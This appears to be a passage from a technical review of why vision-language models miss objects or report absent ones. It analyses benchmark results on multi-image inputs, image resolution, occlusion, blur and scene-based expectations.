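*More Images, More Problems?* nevertheless concludes that the decline comes mainly from the length of the input, not the number of images. The evidence is an experiment that shortened the input without removing any images. It used sets of ten photos, three of which contained objects to count. LLaVA-OneVision turns each photo into about 730 visual tokens, so ten photos make about 7,300. The experiment pooled these tokens before they reached the language model, replacing each run of neighbouring tokens with their average. Pooling four at a time leaves about 1,825 tokens, and eight at a time about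 910.

Averaging tokens to make the sequence four to eight times shorter raised accuracy in every model, even though averaging discards information and the models had not been trained on averaged tokens. LLaVA-OneVision did best when all ten photos together took up about as many tokens as one or two photos normally do.

A control experiment tested whether the models did better because they had less distracting detail, rather than because the input was shorter. It shrank each photo and enlarged it again before the vision encoder processed it, which blurred the photo but left the number of visual tokens unchanged. This didn't produce the same gains, so losing detail doesn't explain the improvement.

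The control doesn't rule out every other explanation. Blurring removes detail before the vision encoder processes the photo, while pooling averages vectors that the encoder computed from the sharp photo, so the two remove different information. Pooling also makes the words of the question a larger share of the input, which could help a model follow the question regardless of the input's total length.

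Other results in the same paper are hard to square with length as the main cause:

- In balanced counting, accuracy collapsed while the number of photos stayed at seven.
- With all the objects in one photo, going from 2 photos to 35 made the input more than 17 times as long and cost LLaVA-OneVision only 12.5 points.
- In a task that asks which kind of object appears in every photo, accuracy stayed about the same as the sets grew. This task has no distractors, and a model can often get by with only some of the photos.

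The findings are compatible if longer inputs cause errors mostly by making it harder to combine information across photos. The pooling experiment used photo sets with the objects spread across three photos, so combining mattered. The published results don't include the same experiment with all the objects in one photo. If pooling helped much less there, that would support this explanation, but if it helped just as much, length would look like a separate cause.

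In a further test, the models got all the photos of a set pasted into one large grid, which left a single image but kept the input about the same length. If having separate images were the problem, the grid should have helped consistently, but the results were mixed. Finding the odd one out became easier for five of the six models, with Qwen2-VL-7B rising from 35.3% to 51.1%. Finding the object common to all photos became harder for four of them, and the same model fell from 61.3% to 51.7%. The boundaries between images therefore don't seem to be the main obstacle, though a grid also lets the vision encoder process parts of neighbouring photos together.

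### What attention does and doesn't explain

In each layer of a language model, every token takes in information from the tokens before it, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. *More Images, More Problems?* measured these weights in LLaVA-OneVision on 50 sets of images. Visual tokens drew heavily on other images in the early layers, but from about the middle of the network they drew mostly on other parts of the same image. The pattern was the same with four images and with six.

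It is tempting to conclude that models fail to combine images because the later layers stop connecting them. The paper's own attempt at a remedy suggests otherwise. It retrained LLaVA-OneVision on about 198,000 new multi-image examples, along with some of the model's original training data. One version also had a mask that prevented visual tokens in the later layers from drawing on other images at all. If those connections were what the model lacked, cutting the last of them should have made it worse. Average scores over MIMIC's four tasks were:

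| Model size | Original | Retrained, no mask | Retrained, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 26.4 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.8 | 54.7 | 46.4 |
| 7 billion | 54.0 | not run | 63.8 |

Masking the later layers raised the smallest model's average score, while masking the early layers hurt its performance. With the later layers masked, it got better at listing objects and finding the odd one out but slightly worse at counting (35.8%, against 37.8% without the mask). Masking made the 1.5-billion-parameter model clearly worse overall. The 7-billion-parameter model has no unmasked version to compare with, so we can't say how much of its improvement came from the mask. Most of the improvement in the two smaller models came from retraining, with or without a mask.

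The columns also differ in training. All of the language model's weights were retrained in the unmasked versions, but only a small set of added weights was trained in the masked ones, so the effect of the mask itself is uncertain. The smallest model's results do show that a model can do fairly well without those late connections. The mask still let the words of the question draw on every image, so the model may combine information from the images at those words.

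Li and colleagues noticed that models often attend to some images much more than others. They tried a gentler intervention, adjusting the attention weights during answering to spread attention more evenly across the images. On MIHBench's questions about whether an object is in all three images, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 71.6% to 73.3%. The other three models gained less than one point. Uneven attention may contribute to the errors, but evening it out this way fixes few of them.

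All this evidence about causes comes from open models rather than commercial ones, and most of it is from 2024. The appendix to *More Images, More Problems?* adds a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision and two newer models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B. These models also counted well when all the objects were in one photo, but worse when the objects were spread across several. MIMIC measures counting, listing and comparing, and a model can get a total wrong even if it would correctly say that each photo contains the object.

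### Answering from a single image

Based on its results, MIMIC suggests that current models "behave as single-image models". The pooling experiment only weakly supports this, because the shortened input still contained all ten photos. A more direct test is to hide images and see whether the answer changes.

*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) is such a test. It began with 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks. Two language models and human reviewers checked whether each question needed more than one image. For 24.2% of the questions, one image or the question text alone was enough. A benchmark with many such questions will make combining images look easier than it is, because a model can answer them correctly using at most one image.

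They then turned images uniformly grey. The number, order and size of the images stayed the same, and only their content disappeared. Each of 23 open models answered with every image grey, with one image visible and with all of them visible. The measure of interest is how much of the benefit of having images a single one provides:

- recovery = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

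The median recovery was 78% for the questions that the reviewers had removed because one image or the text sufficed, and 18% for the questions they had kept. For example, a model that scores 30% with no images and 60% with all of them would score about 53% with one image on the removed questions and 35% on the kept ones. This mainly confirms that the reviewers sorted the questions well.

For each question that needed several images, Cho and colleagues recorded the answers a model gave when it could see only one image at a time. If the model answered wrongly with all the images visible, they checked whether that answer matched any of its single-image answers.

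| Model | Wrong answers that repeat a one-image answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.6% | 46.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 81.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.4% | 48.8% |

The chance level is high because one-image answers often include several of the wrong options. If a question has three wrong options and the model picks two of them when it sees single images, a random wrong answer would match one of those two times out of three. Some matches could also occur because the model prefers a certain answer whatever it sees. But when Cho and colleagues excluded answers that the model also gave when every image was grey, 66% to 69% of the remaining errors repeated a one-image answer, compared with 46% to 52% by chance.

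This is good evidence that single images lead models towards wrong answers, but it doesn't prove that a model ignored the other images. The model could have misread one image and still combined all of them properly. For example, if it mistakes a goat for a dog in the third photo, it may give the same wrong answer whether it sees that photo alone or with the others.

A training experiment makes it more plausible that models tend to answer from a single image. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and ordinarily gives every word of an answer the same credit. Cho and colleagues instead gave more of the credit or blame to words that no single image could explain. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on their benchmark from 40.7% to 46.7%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 41.7%. The two newer models in the table above also improved, by 2.6 and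 4.9 points. After this training, a smaller share of the models' errors repeated a one-image answer than after ordinary reinforcement learning.

When Cho and colleagues replaced the grey images with photos from unrelated questions, median recovery fell from 78% to 65% on the removed questions and from 18% to 14% on the others. The number of images stayed the same, so the content of distractors also seems to do some harm. Most of the benefit remained, though, which fits the MIMIC result that distractors did only modest harm when one photo held all the relevant information.

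Current commercial models were tested only on a smaller set of 400 difficult questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 67.9%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 64.1% and GPT-6 Astra at 62.8%, so questions about several images still cause errors in the newest models. But these 400 questions were chosen because they were hard for open models, and there are no scores for the same questions with fewer distractors or less spread. The test with grey images covered only open models, so we don't know whether commercial models also rely on single images.

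### Which way the errors go

ASTERISM and MIMIC measure mainly accuracy. MIHBench is the most informative about the direction of errors, because it reports both recall and yes rates. Half of its correct answers are yes, so the false-positive rate is twice the yes rate minus the recall. That makes it possible to compare two of its tasks, one asking whether a kind of object is in all three images and the other whether the very same object is in all four:

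| Model | In all three: false negatives | In all three: false positives | Same object: false negatives | Same object: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48% | 8% | 18% | 44% |
| Mantis | 68% | 4% | 11% | about 63% |
| InternVL2.5 | 43% | 9% | 15% | 43% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 37% | 11% | 1% | 95% |

The same models make opposite errors on the two tasks. When asked whether an object is in all three images, they mostly say no too often. This is partly because errors accumulate, since missing the object in just one image leads to a wrong no. Some of the answers counted as false negatives may also be correct, because a program produced the labels and may have listed objects that aren't there.

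In the same-object task, the correct answer is no when three images show one object from different angles and the fourth shows something of an entirely different kind. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave answered yes for 95% of those sets. It could probably distinguish the objects, but it may have based its answer on the matching images, or it may tend to answer yes to questions phrased this way. Li and colleagues found that Mantis missed the odd image more often when it came later in the set. Mantis also gave more false positives when they put the odd image first and added more matching images.

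Common-O counts only false positives. Most models, with the exception of Llama 4, produced them more often with two scenes than with one, and 53% of answers about two scenes listed at least one wrong object. An object visible in only one scene counts as a false positive if the model says it is in both. Some of these errors therefore come from mixing up the scenes rather than from reporting objects that appear in neither.

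Visual Haystacks compared questions about several relevant photos with questions about one. Models did better on the several-photo questions when a single photo could settle the answer, which happens when the answer to an "any" question is yes or the answer to an "all" question is no. They did worse when they had to check every relevant photo. This pattern is what we would expect if errors accumulate from photo to photo. However, the paper grouped results by how many photos an answer required and didn't give separate rates for the two kinds of error.

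## What happens when objects are small, partly hidden or blurred?

Most models shrink or compress a photo before the language model reads it, so an object that a person can see clearly can reach the language model with very little detail. Suppose a phone takes a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, and a bunch of keys on a far shelf covers 0.1% of it. The keys cover 12,000 pixels, a square of about 110 by 110, which is plenty for a person who zooms in. A model with a fixed input size might resize the photo to 384 by 384 pixels. The keys would then cover about 147 pixels, an area of roughly 11 by 14.

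The vision encoder then cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A grid of 27 by 27 fits into 384 pixels, which makes 729 patches:

- an object covering 1% of the image fills 0.01 × 729 ≈ 7.3 patches
- an object covering 0.1% fills 0.001 × 729 ≈ 0.7 of a patch

The keys fill less than one patch, and the encoder can't recover detail that resizing has averaged away. Some older models had even coarser grids. *DAMRO* (2024) reports 16 by 16 patches for InstructBLIP and 24 by 24 for LLaVA-1.5, so an object covering 1% of the image fills 2.6 patches in InstructBLIP and 5.8 in LLaVA-1.5.

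Doubling the resolution to 768 by 768 pixels gives a grid of 54 by 54, or 2,916 patches, and the keys then fill almost three patches. This also produces about four times as many visual tokens, and longer inputs may themselves cause errors, as the pooling experiment with ten photos suggested. Tiling cuts a large photo into pieces and encodes each piece separately, often along with a small version of the whole photo. This preserves detail but also adds tokens, and the edge of a tile can cut an object in two.

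Cropping the photo to half its width and height quadruples the share of the image that the keys cover, without adding any tokens. But someone has to know where to crop, and cropping also removes surroundings that might have helped or misled the model. *DO-Bench* (2026) uses a cropping test to help diagnose a model's errors. None of these methods can add detail that the original photo lacks.

### Small objects

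*CIVET* (2025) varied image size and object size separately. Enlarging images of synthetic objects from 336 by 336 pixels to 672 by 672 raised accuracy, but enlarging them further to 1,344 by 1,344 did not raise it significantly more. Shrinking the objects to a quarter of their regular size lowered every model's accuracy in most cases. The questions were about an object's properties and position, so the results don't show how often a model would miss a small object altogether.

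Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Closely*, measured how a model's output changes as an object shrinks. They made three images in which a car gets further away while a person stays the same size as a control. For each image they recorded the logits for "car" and "person", which are the raw scores the model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. The logit for "car" fell almost in line with the car's area. The logit for "person" hardly changed, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the images lowered the score for "car".

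Three images are too few to establish a general rule. Ma and colleagues write that the logit is proportional to the object's share of the image, but proportionality requires a fixed zero, which logits don't have. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability the same, because only the differences between them matter. If the logit for "car" drops by 1 and the others stay the same, the odds of "car" against any other word fall by a factor of about 2.7. If the model strongly favoured "car", that logit could drop by several points and the model could still name the car. The experiment suggests that evidence for an object weakens as the object shrinks, but it doesn't show at what size the model starts giving false negatives.

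### Partly hidden objects

An object behind another one can be hard to recognize even when it is large and sharp. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real photos of objects in full view, pasting an AI-generated object over or near each one. The researchers therefore knew exactly how much of the original object was hidden and what the hidden part looked like. Their benchmark, O-Bench, has 1,365 such images and 4,588 questions, and they tested 22 models on it.

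In one of the simplest tasks, the model has to say whether an object, such as a bottle, is partly hidden. People got 96.7% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best among the models, with 76.9%, while the larger of two DeepSeek-VL2 models got only 38.5%. Claude 4 Opus got 51.4% when allowed to reason before answering and 43.5% when not, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 77% either way.

A score of 38.5% on a yes/no task is worse than guessing, probably because the model tended to answer no in a test where most of the correct answers were yes. Liu and colleagues found that most of the open models recognized fewer than half of the partly hidden objects as partly hidden, which they call an "overly conservative bias". That suggests a high criterion for answering yes, though recall alone can't prove it. These errors are also false negatives about occlusion, not presence, so a model that wrongly says nothing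 is covering a bottle may still have detected the bottle.

In a harder task, models had to choose the right description of the whole object, including the hidden part, from four options. They averaged 57.3% accuracy when less than 20% of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least 40% was. Some decline is unavoidable, because the models have to infer more of the object. But people scored 91.3% overall, so most of the questions were answerable.

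O-Bench excludes objects that are too hidden to recognize, and none of its tasks involves judging whether an object is present. Min and colleagues' hard positives come closer to testing this, but they mix partly hidden objects with small ones.

### Noise, blur and compression

Blur and noise don't change how many patches an object covers, but they make each patch less informative. *Hallu-PI* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers before and after several kinds of damage to the image, including "weather" effects such as snow and fog, and "digital" changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The models answered questions in pairs, one with the correct answer yes and one with the correct answer no, and got credit only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%.

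| Both answers right (%) | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 47.3 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 47.8 | 34.0 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 46.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 37.5 |
| CogVLM | 49.0 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 42.8 | 48.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.0 | 42.6 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 36.8 |

Ding and colleagues' results are mixed, although they write that every model did worse under every kind of change. Noise and blur made little difference to most models, and LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better with weather effects. GPT-4V's score with weather effects is 47.8% in this comparison but 40.1% in another table in the paper. Digital changes lowered the scores of all nine models, though three had scored below 25% on clean images, so their scores had little room to fall.

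The paired score penalizes both kinds of error without separating them. Ding and colleagues also scored the models' free descriptions with a version of CHAIR, which counts only false positives. GPT-4V's score rose from 66.1% on clean images to 68.4% with blur. But two thirds of the objects it named in clean images counted as hallucinated, so the lists of correct objects were probably incomplete, and a change of two points means little.

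Pasting four photos into one grid lowered scores more. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 43.0% to 8.0% on the paired questions, and GPT-4V fell from 47.3% to 34.3%. When the input size is fixed, a grid leaves each photo with a quarter of the patches. But the model also has to find the right photo, so we can't attribute the whole drop to smaller objects.

More recent models also seem to cope with mild noise. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SciFigBench, a set of 250 charts from scientific papers, and scored their descriptions out of 100 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 on clean charts, 91.3 with noise, 87.0 with low contrast and 70.2 when the chart was tilted by 15 degrees. The clean score covers all 250 charts and the others cover only 100 of them, so small differences may not be real, but the drop from tilting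 is large. People can easily read a slightly tilted chart, so we can't reliably judge how hard an image is for a model by how hard it looks to us.

### Errors that outlast the bad image

In a video or a long conversation, a model may see something blurred at first and clearly later. In *DIQ-H*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models then correct themselves. They added motion blur, sensor noise or compression to only some frames of a sequence and asked questions along the way. In their illustration, a model mistakes a red car for a blue truck in one bad frame and keeps describing a blue truck after the picture is clear again.

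Lin and colleagues tested 16 models, none newer than 2024. The recovery rate, the share of a model's mistakes that it later corrects, was highest for GPT-4o at 78.5% and only 38.9% for Phi-3-Vision. The hallucination rate here is the share of all answers that are wrong, including false positives, false negatives and other mistakes. It ranged from 15.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 31.4% for Phi-3-Vision. They report a hallucination rate on clean sequences only for LLaVA-7B, whose rate rose from 16.9% to 27.5% when they degraded the frames.

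It isn't clear why the errors persist. The model's input still contains both the earlier frames and its own wrong answer, and a model that has written "blue truck" may give later answers that are consistent with it. A simple control would be to delete the earlier answer and ask about the clean frame again. If the error disappeared, the text of the conversation would be the more likely cause.

The ranking of the models is uncertain too. The test adjusts the damage to each frame according to the model's earlier accuracy and hallucination rate, so two models may not have been tested on equally bad images. Another vision-language model produced many of the reference answers. Lin and colleagues filtered out those that seemed to have low confidence, but some high-confidence mistakes could remain.

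### Why weak evidence causes both errors

The obvious result of a poor view is a false negative. But a model that can't see much may also fall back on what it expects, which can produce a false positive. A simple calculation shows how both can happen:

- odds after looking = odds before looking × weight of the visual evidence

Suppose 70% of kitchens have a toaster, so the odds of a toaster before looking at the photo are 7 to 3, or about 2.3. A clear photo of a kitchen without one might divide those odds by 100, and the model correctly answers no. A blurred photo of the same kitchen might only halve them to about 1.2, which still slightly favours a toaster, and the model gives a false positive.

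Now suppose 5% of kitchens contain a bicycle, so the odds are about 0.05. If there is one, a clear photo might multiply the odds by 100, to about 5, and the model answers yes. A blurred photo might multiply them by only 5, to about 0.26, and the model misses the bicycle. The same blur produces a false positive for an expected object and a false negative for an unexpected one. Real models may not combine evidence this neatly, but experiments with noisy images fit the pattern.

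In the best-known experiments, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added random noise to images in many small steps (*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*). Each step multiplies the image by √(1 − γ) and adds noise with variance γ, so after t steps a fraction (1 − γ)^(t/2) of the original signal remains. With γ = 0.1, 59% remains after ten steps and 7% after fifty.

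One of their images shows a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, the probability of the word "black" fell, and "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas, became the more probable answers. With noisy images, models also more often reported absent objects that are common in MSCOCO, and absent objects that often appear with something in the picture, such as things usually found with a dining table. The banana is a single example, and the results for objects appear only as charts covering models from 2023. Still, the errors tended towards what is typical, which blurred vision alone would not explain.

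Leng and colleagues used this effect to correct models' answers. Their method, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on both the original image and a noisy copy, then favours words that the original supports more strongly:

- adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the original − α × logit with the noisy copy

In an invented example with α = 1, "yellow" has a logit of 3 with the original image and 4 with the noisy copy, while "black" has 2.5 and 0.5. Without the adjustment, the model would answer "yellow". The adjusted logits are 2 for "yellow" and 4.5 for "black", so it answers "black" instead.

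Subtracting a model's expectations doesn't always reduce errors. In tests on POPE by Ma and colleagues, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 82.7% to 87.3% when the absent objects were common ones, but it lowered LLaVA-NeXT's from 89.3% to 87.8% when they were chosen at random. Presumably, some of the errors have causes other than expectations, or the noisy copy measures the model's expectations imperfectly.

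Ma and colleagues also tested the same idea more recently, using a blank image instead of a noisy one. When they changed the opening words of the prompt from "In this picture," to "On the road,", the logit for "car" rose substantially. The change had the same effect with the picture containing the smallest car. This time the cue came from the text, and they again measured logits rather than answers.

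Ding and colleagues cropped pictures containing letters of the alphabet and asked models about what was left. The share of responses containing a hallucination rose from 33.3% to 73.3% for GPT-4V and from 26.7% to 56.7% for Gemini. The researchers suggest that models expect the letters of the alphabet to appear together. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 images, but the increases are large, and everything left in the pictures was clearly visible.

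### Do models say when they can't see?

A model with a poor view can say that the image is unreadable instead of answering yes or no. Oamen and colleagues tested this by blurring one piece of text in each chart until nobody could read it. In 228 charts, a reader couldn't work out the missing text from the rest of the chart. In another 215, a careful reader could infer it, for example from the other numbers on an axis. Human reviewers confirmed each choice.

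The models then had to answer a question about the blurred text, such as which label appears second in the legend, with no hint that anyone had altered the chart. When the text was unrecoverable, Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71% of cases, and no other model did so in more than 19%. GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty in 8% of cases and gave a specific answer in 96%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a response can do both. In one chart, the label read "Academic Funding" before it was blurred, and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart.

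Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the specific answers about unrecoverable text were correct. When the text was inferable, 66% of Gemini's specific answers and 59% of GPT-5.2's were correct, so training models to refuse whenever something is blurred would lose many correct answers. GPT-5.2 seems either unable to tell inferable text from unrecoverable text or not inclined to act on the difference.

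The form of the request affects how often models acknowledge unreadable text. GPT-5.2 did so in 23% of cases when describing the chart, but in only 8% when answering questions about it. A question about a particular label implies that the label is legible, which may push the model to name something. Gemini, however, acknowledged unreadable text less often in descriptions (59%) than in answers to questions (71%). These results rely on another model, GPT-4o, to judge the answers, and they only cover text in charts, so we don't know whether the same models would acknowledge as often that an object in a photo is blurred.

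A model's word probabilities may not reveal that visual evidence is missing. Removing the image didn't reliably make LLaVA-1.5's output look less certain. *NoLan* (2026) measured the entropy of that output, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible words. On POPE, average entropy was 0.65 with the image and 0.69 without it. On LLaVA-Bench, which has more open-ended questions, entropy was lower without the image, at 3.55 compared with 4.19.

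A warning in the prompt may help. When Ding and colleagues told GPT-4V to pay attention to possible problems with the image, 46.7% of its descriptions of blurred images contained a hallucination, down from 54.6%. Its score on the paired questions rose from 41.8% to 49.3%. That is higher than the 47.3% it scored on clean images without a warning, so the warning may make the model more careful in general rather than better at dealing with blur.

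## How do familiar scenes mislead models?

A model that can't see a toaster clearly may still report one, because it has learned that kitchens usually have toasters. Ordinary training is enough to produce this expectation. The model learns to predict the text that goes with each image, and the less probability it gives the right word, the larger its penalty. Suppose 80% of the training photos with a table also have a chair. A model that has only made out the table does best, on average, by giving "chair" a probability of 80%. The model needs this rule because chairs are often dark, small or half hidden.

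Li and colleagues, who built POPE in 2023, provided the first systematic evidence. They looked at which absent objects four models mentioned when describing MSCOCO photos. The ten most common kinds of object in MSCOCO accounted for 42% to 55% of the hallucinated objects. If all 80 kinds were equally likely to be hallucinated, any ten would account for 12.5%. In photos with a dining table, the ten kinds that most often appear with dining tables accounted for 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects.

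They therefore chose POPE's absent objects in three ways. The random version picks any object that isn't in the photo. The popular version picks the missing objects that are most common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version picks the missing objects that most often appear with the ones in the photo. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an expanded POPE with 27,000 questions, using 500 photos from each of three collections and six questions per photo in each version.

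POPE was a poor test of contextual bias for some 2023 models. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered yes to more than 95% of the questions even in the random version, so a misleading scene could hardly raise that rate.

### Two ways to measure association

People appear in so many photos that they often appear with tables, whether or not tables have anything to do with people. A count of shared photos therefore mixes how common an object is with how closely it goes with the scene. Two measures treat this differently:

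- conditional probability = photos with both objects / photos with a table
- pointwise mutual information (PMI) = log₂ of (share of photos with both / (share with a table × share with the other object))

Imagine a collection of 10,000 photos, of which 1,000 have a table.

| Object | Photos with it | Photos with it and a table | Conditional probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 2,000 | 800 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
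| Person | 5,000 | 600 | 0.6 | 0.26 bits |
| Candlestick | 50 | 40 | 0.04 | 3 bits |

If tables and chairs were unrelated, about 200 photos would have both. The actual number is four times as high, which is two doublings, so the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 2 bits. People appear with tables only 1.2 times as often as they would by chance.

If a test needs two hard negatives for a photo of a bare table, ranking objects by conditional probability would select a chair and a person, while ranking by PMI would select a candlestick and a chair. If a model wrongly reports a person, the table may have had little influence, since half of all the photos include people. A candlestick tests the association with tables more directly, but a model that has learned that only 4% of tables have one probably won't report one that isn't there. PMI is also unreliable for rare objects. An object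 that appears in only two photos, both with tables, would get 3.3 bits, the highest possible value in this collection.

POPE's adversarial version ranks objects by how often they appear together, which favours common objects, as conditional probability does. If a model gives more false positives on this version than on the popular version, the extra ones are more likely to come from association than from commonness alone. Neither measure captures a whole scene. On a baseball field, the grass, the fence and the players' poses all suggest a ball, but MSCOCO has no labels for most of these cues.

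### Unexpected objects and missing ones

A scene can also make a model overlook something that doesn't belong, such as a train in an office. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested for both errors in *ORIC*. In a pilot, they changed the object in 50 POPE questions but kept the photo and the right answer. For example, a question about a bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% to about 60%, and three open models fell from at least 96% to 56–60%.

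The researchers argue that low-level visual difficulty can't explain this drop, because the photos were identical. But the questions asked about different objects, and a vehicle behind a baseball field may well be smaller and harder to see than the bat. Another question asked about a sheep in a photo of a cow, which also tests whether a model can tell the two animals apart.

The full benchmark, ORIC-Bench, selects its questions automatically. To find unexpected objects, a program sorts the labelled objects in a photo by the area they cover and treats the larger half as the scene. GPT-5 reads the names of those larger objects, without seeing the photo, and guesses whether each smaller object is in it. The objects it guesses are absent become candidates for questions whose right answer is yes.

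To choose objects that are absent from a photo but plausible in it, the program uses CLIP to find the most similar photo. It then ranks the absent objects by how well their names fit that second photo. In one example, the top three were an oven, a microwave and a spoon.

ORIC-Bench has 1,000 questions of each kind. The researchers checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in only 2%, though they rated about 40% as borderline cases. They tested 18 vision-language models, with four wordings of each question. The last two columns below apply the formulas for sensitivity and criterion to their results:

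| Model | False negatives | False positives | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 13.4% | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% | 1.68 | 0.18 |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 18.5% | 32.4% | 1.35 | −0.22 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 6.9% | 45.6% | 1.59 | −0.69 |
| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% | 1.08 | 0.84 |

GPT-5's false-positive rate is calculated from its yes rate of 42.1%. The paper also reports a recall for absent objects that would imply a false-positive rate of 11.4%, but that figure doesn't fit GPT-5's other scores.

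GPT-5 and Molmo are about equally good at telling present objects from absent ones, but GPT-5 mostly misses present objects, while Molmo mostly reports absent ones. The same misleading scenes can therefore produce either error, depending on how readily a model answers yes. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered no to every question, but the scenes weren't the reason, since it did the same on POPE.

These rates don't show how much harm the scenes did, because models also make mistakes on ordinary questions. A better comparison starts with randomly chosen objects and then replaces only the present ones or only the absent ones:

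| Model | False negatives: random → unexpected objects | False positives: random → plausible objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5% → 28.1% | 3.9% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1% → 25.7% | 2.9% → 16.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 19.1% → 31.2% | 2.2% → 18.3% |
| Emu3-Chat | 32.8% → 51.3% | 2.7% → 18.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 4.5% → 8.4% | 14.5% → 47.0% |

In the four vision-language models, unexpected objects raised false negatives by about half, and plausible objects multiplied false positives by four to eight. False positives also more than tripled for the object detector in the last row. This may be because the plausible objects often have look-alikes in the photo, or because the detector has also learned which objects usually appear in a scene.

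Object size complicates the false negatives, because ORIC takes its present objects from the smaller half of each photo. Small objects make up 45% of them, compared with 28% in POPE. Even so, GPT-5 found fewer ORIC objects than POPE objects in every size class:

| GPT-5's recall | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 78.2% | 88.5% | 94.3% |
| ORIC | 67.9% | 71.7% | 84.3% |

The model's recall, weighted by the number of objects in each size class, is about 88% on POPE and 72% on ORIC. If it had kept its POPE recall within each class, ORIC's mix of sizes would have lowered the total by only three points. The unexpected setting is a likely explanation for the other 13 points, but the size classes are broad. One medium object can cover sixteen times the area of another, so ORIC's objects could still be smaller within each class.

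Li, Ling and colleagues also sorted some of the errors that persisted under all four wordings. About half involved expectations from the whole scene rather than from particular objects in it. About half of the questions they had checked by hand were also of this type, so these questions seem to be more common rather than harder, although the researchers conclude that whole scenes are the greatest challenge.

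Further training with reinforcement learning on 600 questions made in the same way reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's false positives from 15.3% to 10.2%, but its false negatives fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%. Its d' rose from 1.68 to 1.98, so the model didn't just become more reluctant to say yes.

However, the unlikely objects in ORIC are always present and the likely ones always absent, so a model could improve by learning to answer the opposite of what the scene suggests. The trained model also improved on AMBER, another benchmark, from 87.5 to 90.5, which suggests it learned more than this shortcut.

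### Erasing an object

*BEAF* (2024) erases an object from a photo and asks a model the same question about both versions. The two versions can differ in just that object, whereas photos of different scenes differ in many ways. Erasing the only apple from a photo of a fruit bowl should change the model's answer to "Is there an apple?" from yes to no.

The two answers together are more informative than either alone. If a model answers yes both times, its answer about the edited photo is a false positive. Answering no both times is correct for the edited photo, but the model also missed the apple in the original, so its second answer is no evidence that it detected the change. According to *Poison as Cure* (2025), the benchmark also includes questions about objects that were left in place, whose answers should stay the same.

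Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* that models often report the erased object as still there. Contextual bias would produce this result, since the rest of the scene is unchanged. But a shadow, a reflection or a smudge left by the editing could also suggest the missing object. Some models also say yes to almost anything. Ruling that out would require knowing how often the same model reports an object that was never in the photo and doesn't belong there.

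### Familiar things with a detail changed

Vo and colleagues did the reverse and added details, such as a fifth leg on a puma or a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, the average accuracy was:

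| Subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Logos | 6.1% |
| Flags | 9.3% |
| Grids with one odd cell | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |

The overall average accuracy was 17.1%, and 75.7% of all answers matched the expected but wrong answer. The average slightly overstates the models' performance because half of the illusions were in their original form. The models got 78% of those right, but only 24% of the altered ones.

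These are errors in counting objects rather than in judging whether they are present, but the yes/no questions come closer to testing object hallucination. The models were asked, for example, whether a five-legged animal was "an animal with 4 legs". Across all the subjects, they correctly said no only 25.1% of the time. A general tendency to say yes could explain some of these errors, but not why the models also gave the usual number when they had to count.

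The grids show that an expectation can mislead a model even if the model didn't learn it in training. The researchers invented patterns in which the number of marks per cell rises towards the centre, then changed a single cell. When models miscounted the marks in that cell, 56% of their wrong answers fitted the surrounding pattern.

Newer models did better on some subjects. GPT-5 got 84.7% of the chess questions right and averaged 30.7% overall, but it scored only 4.8% on the animals. In two families of open models, the larger version gave the expected wrong answer more often than the smaller one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, gave it 67.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the 7B version.

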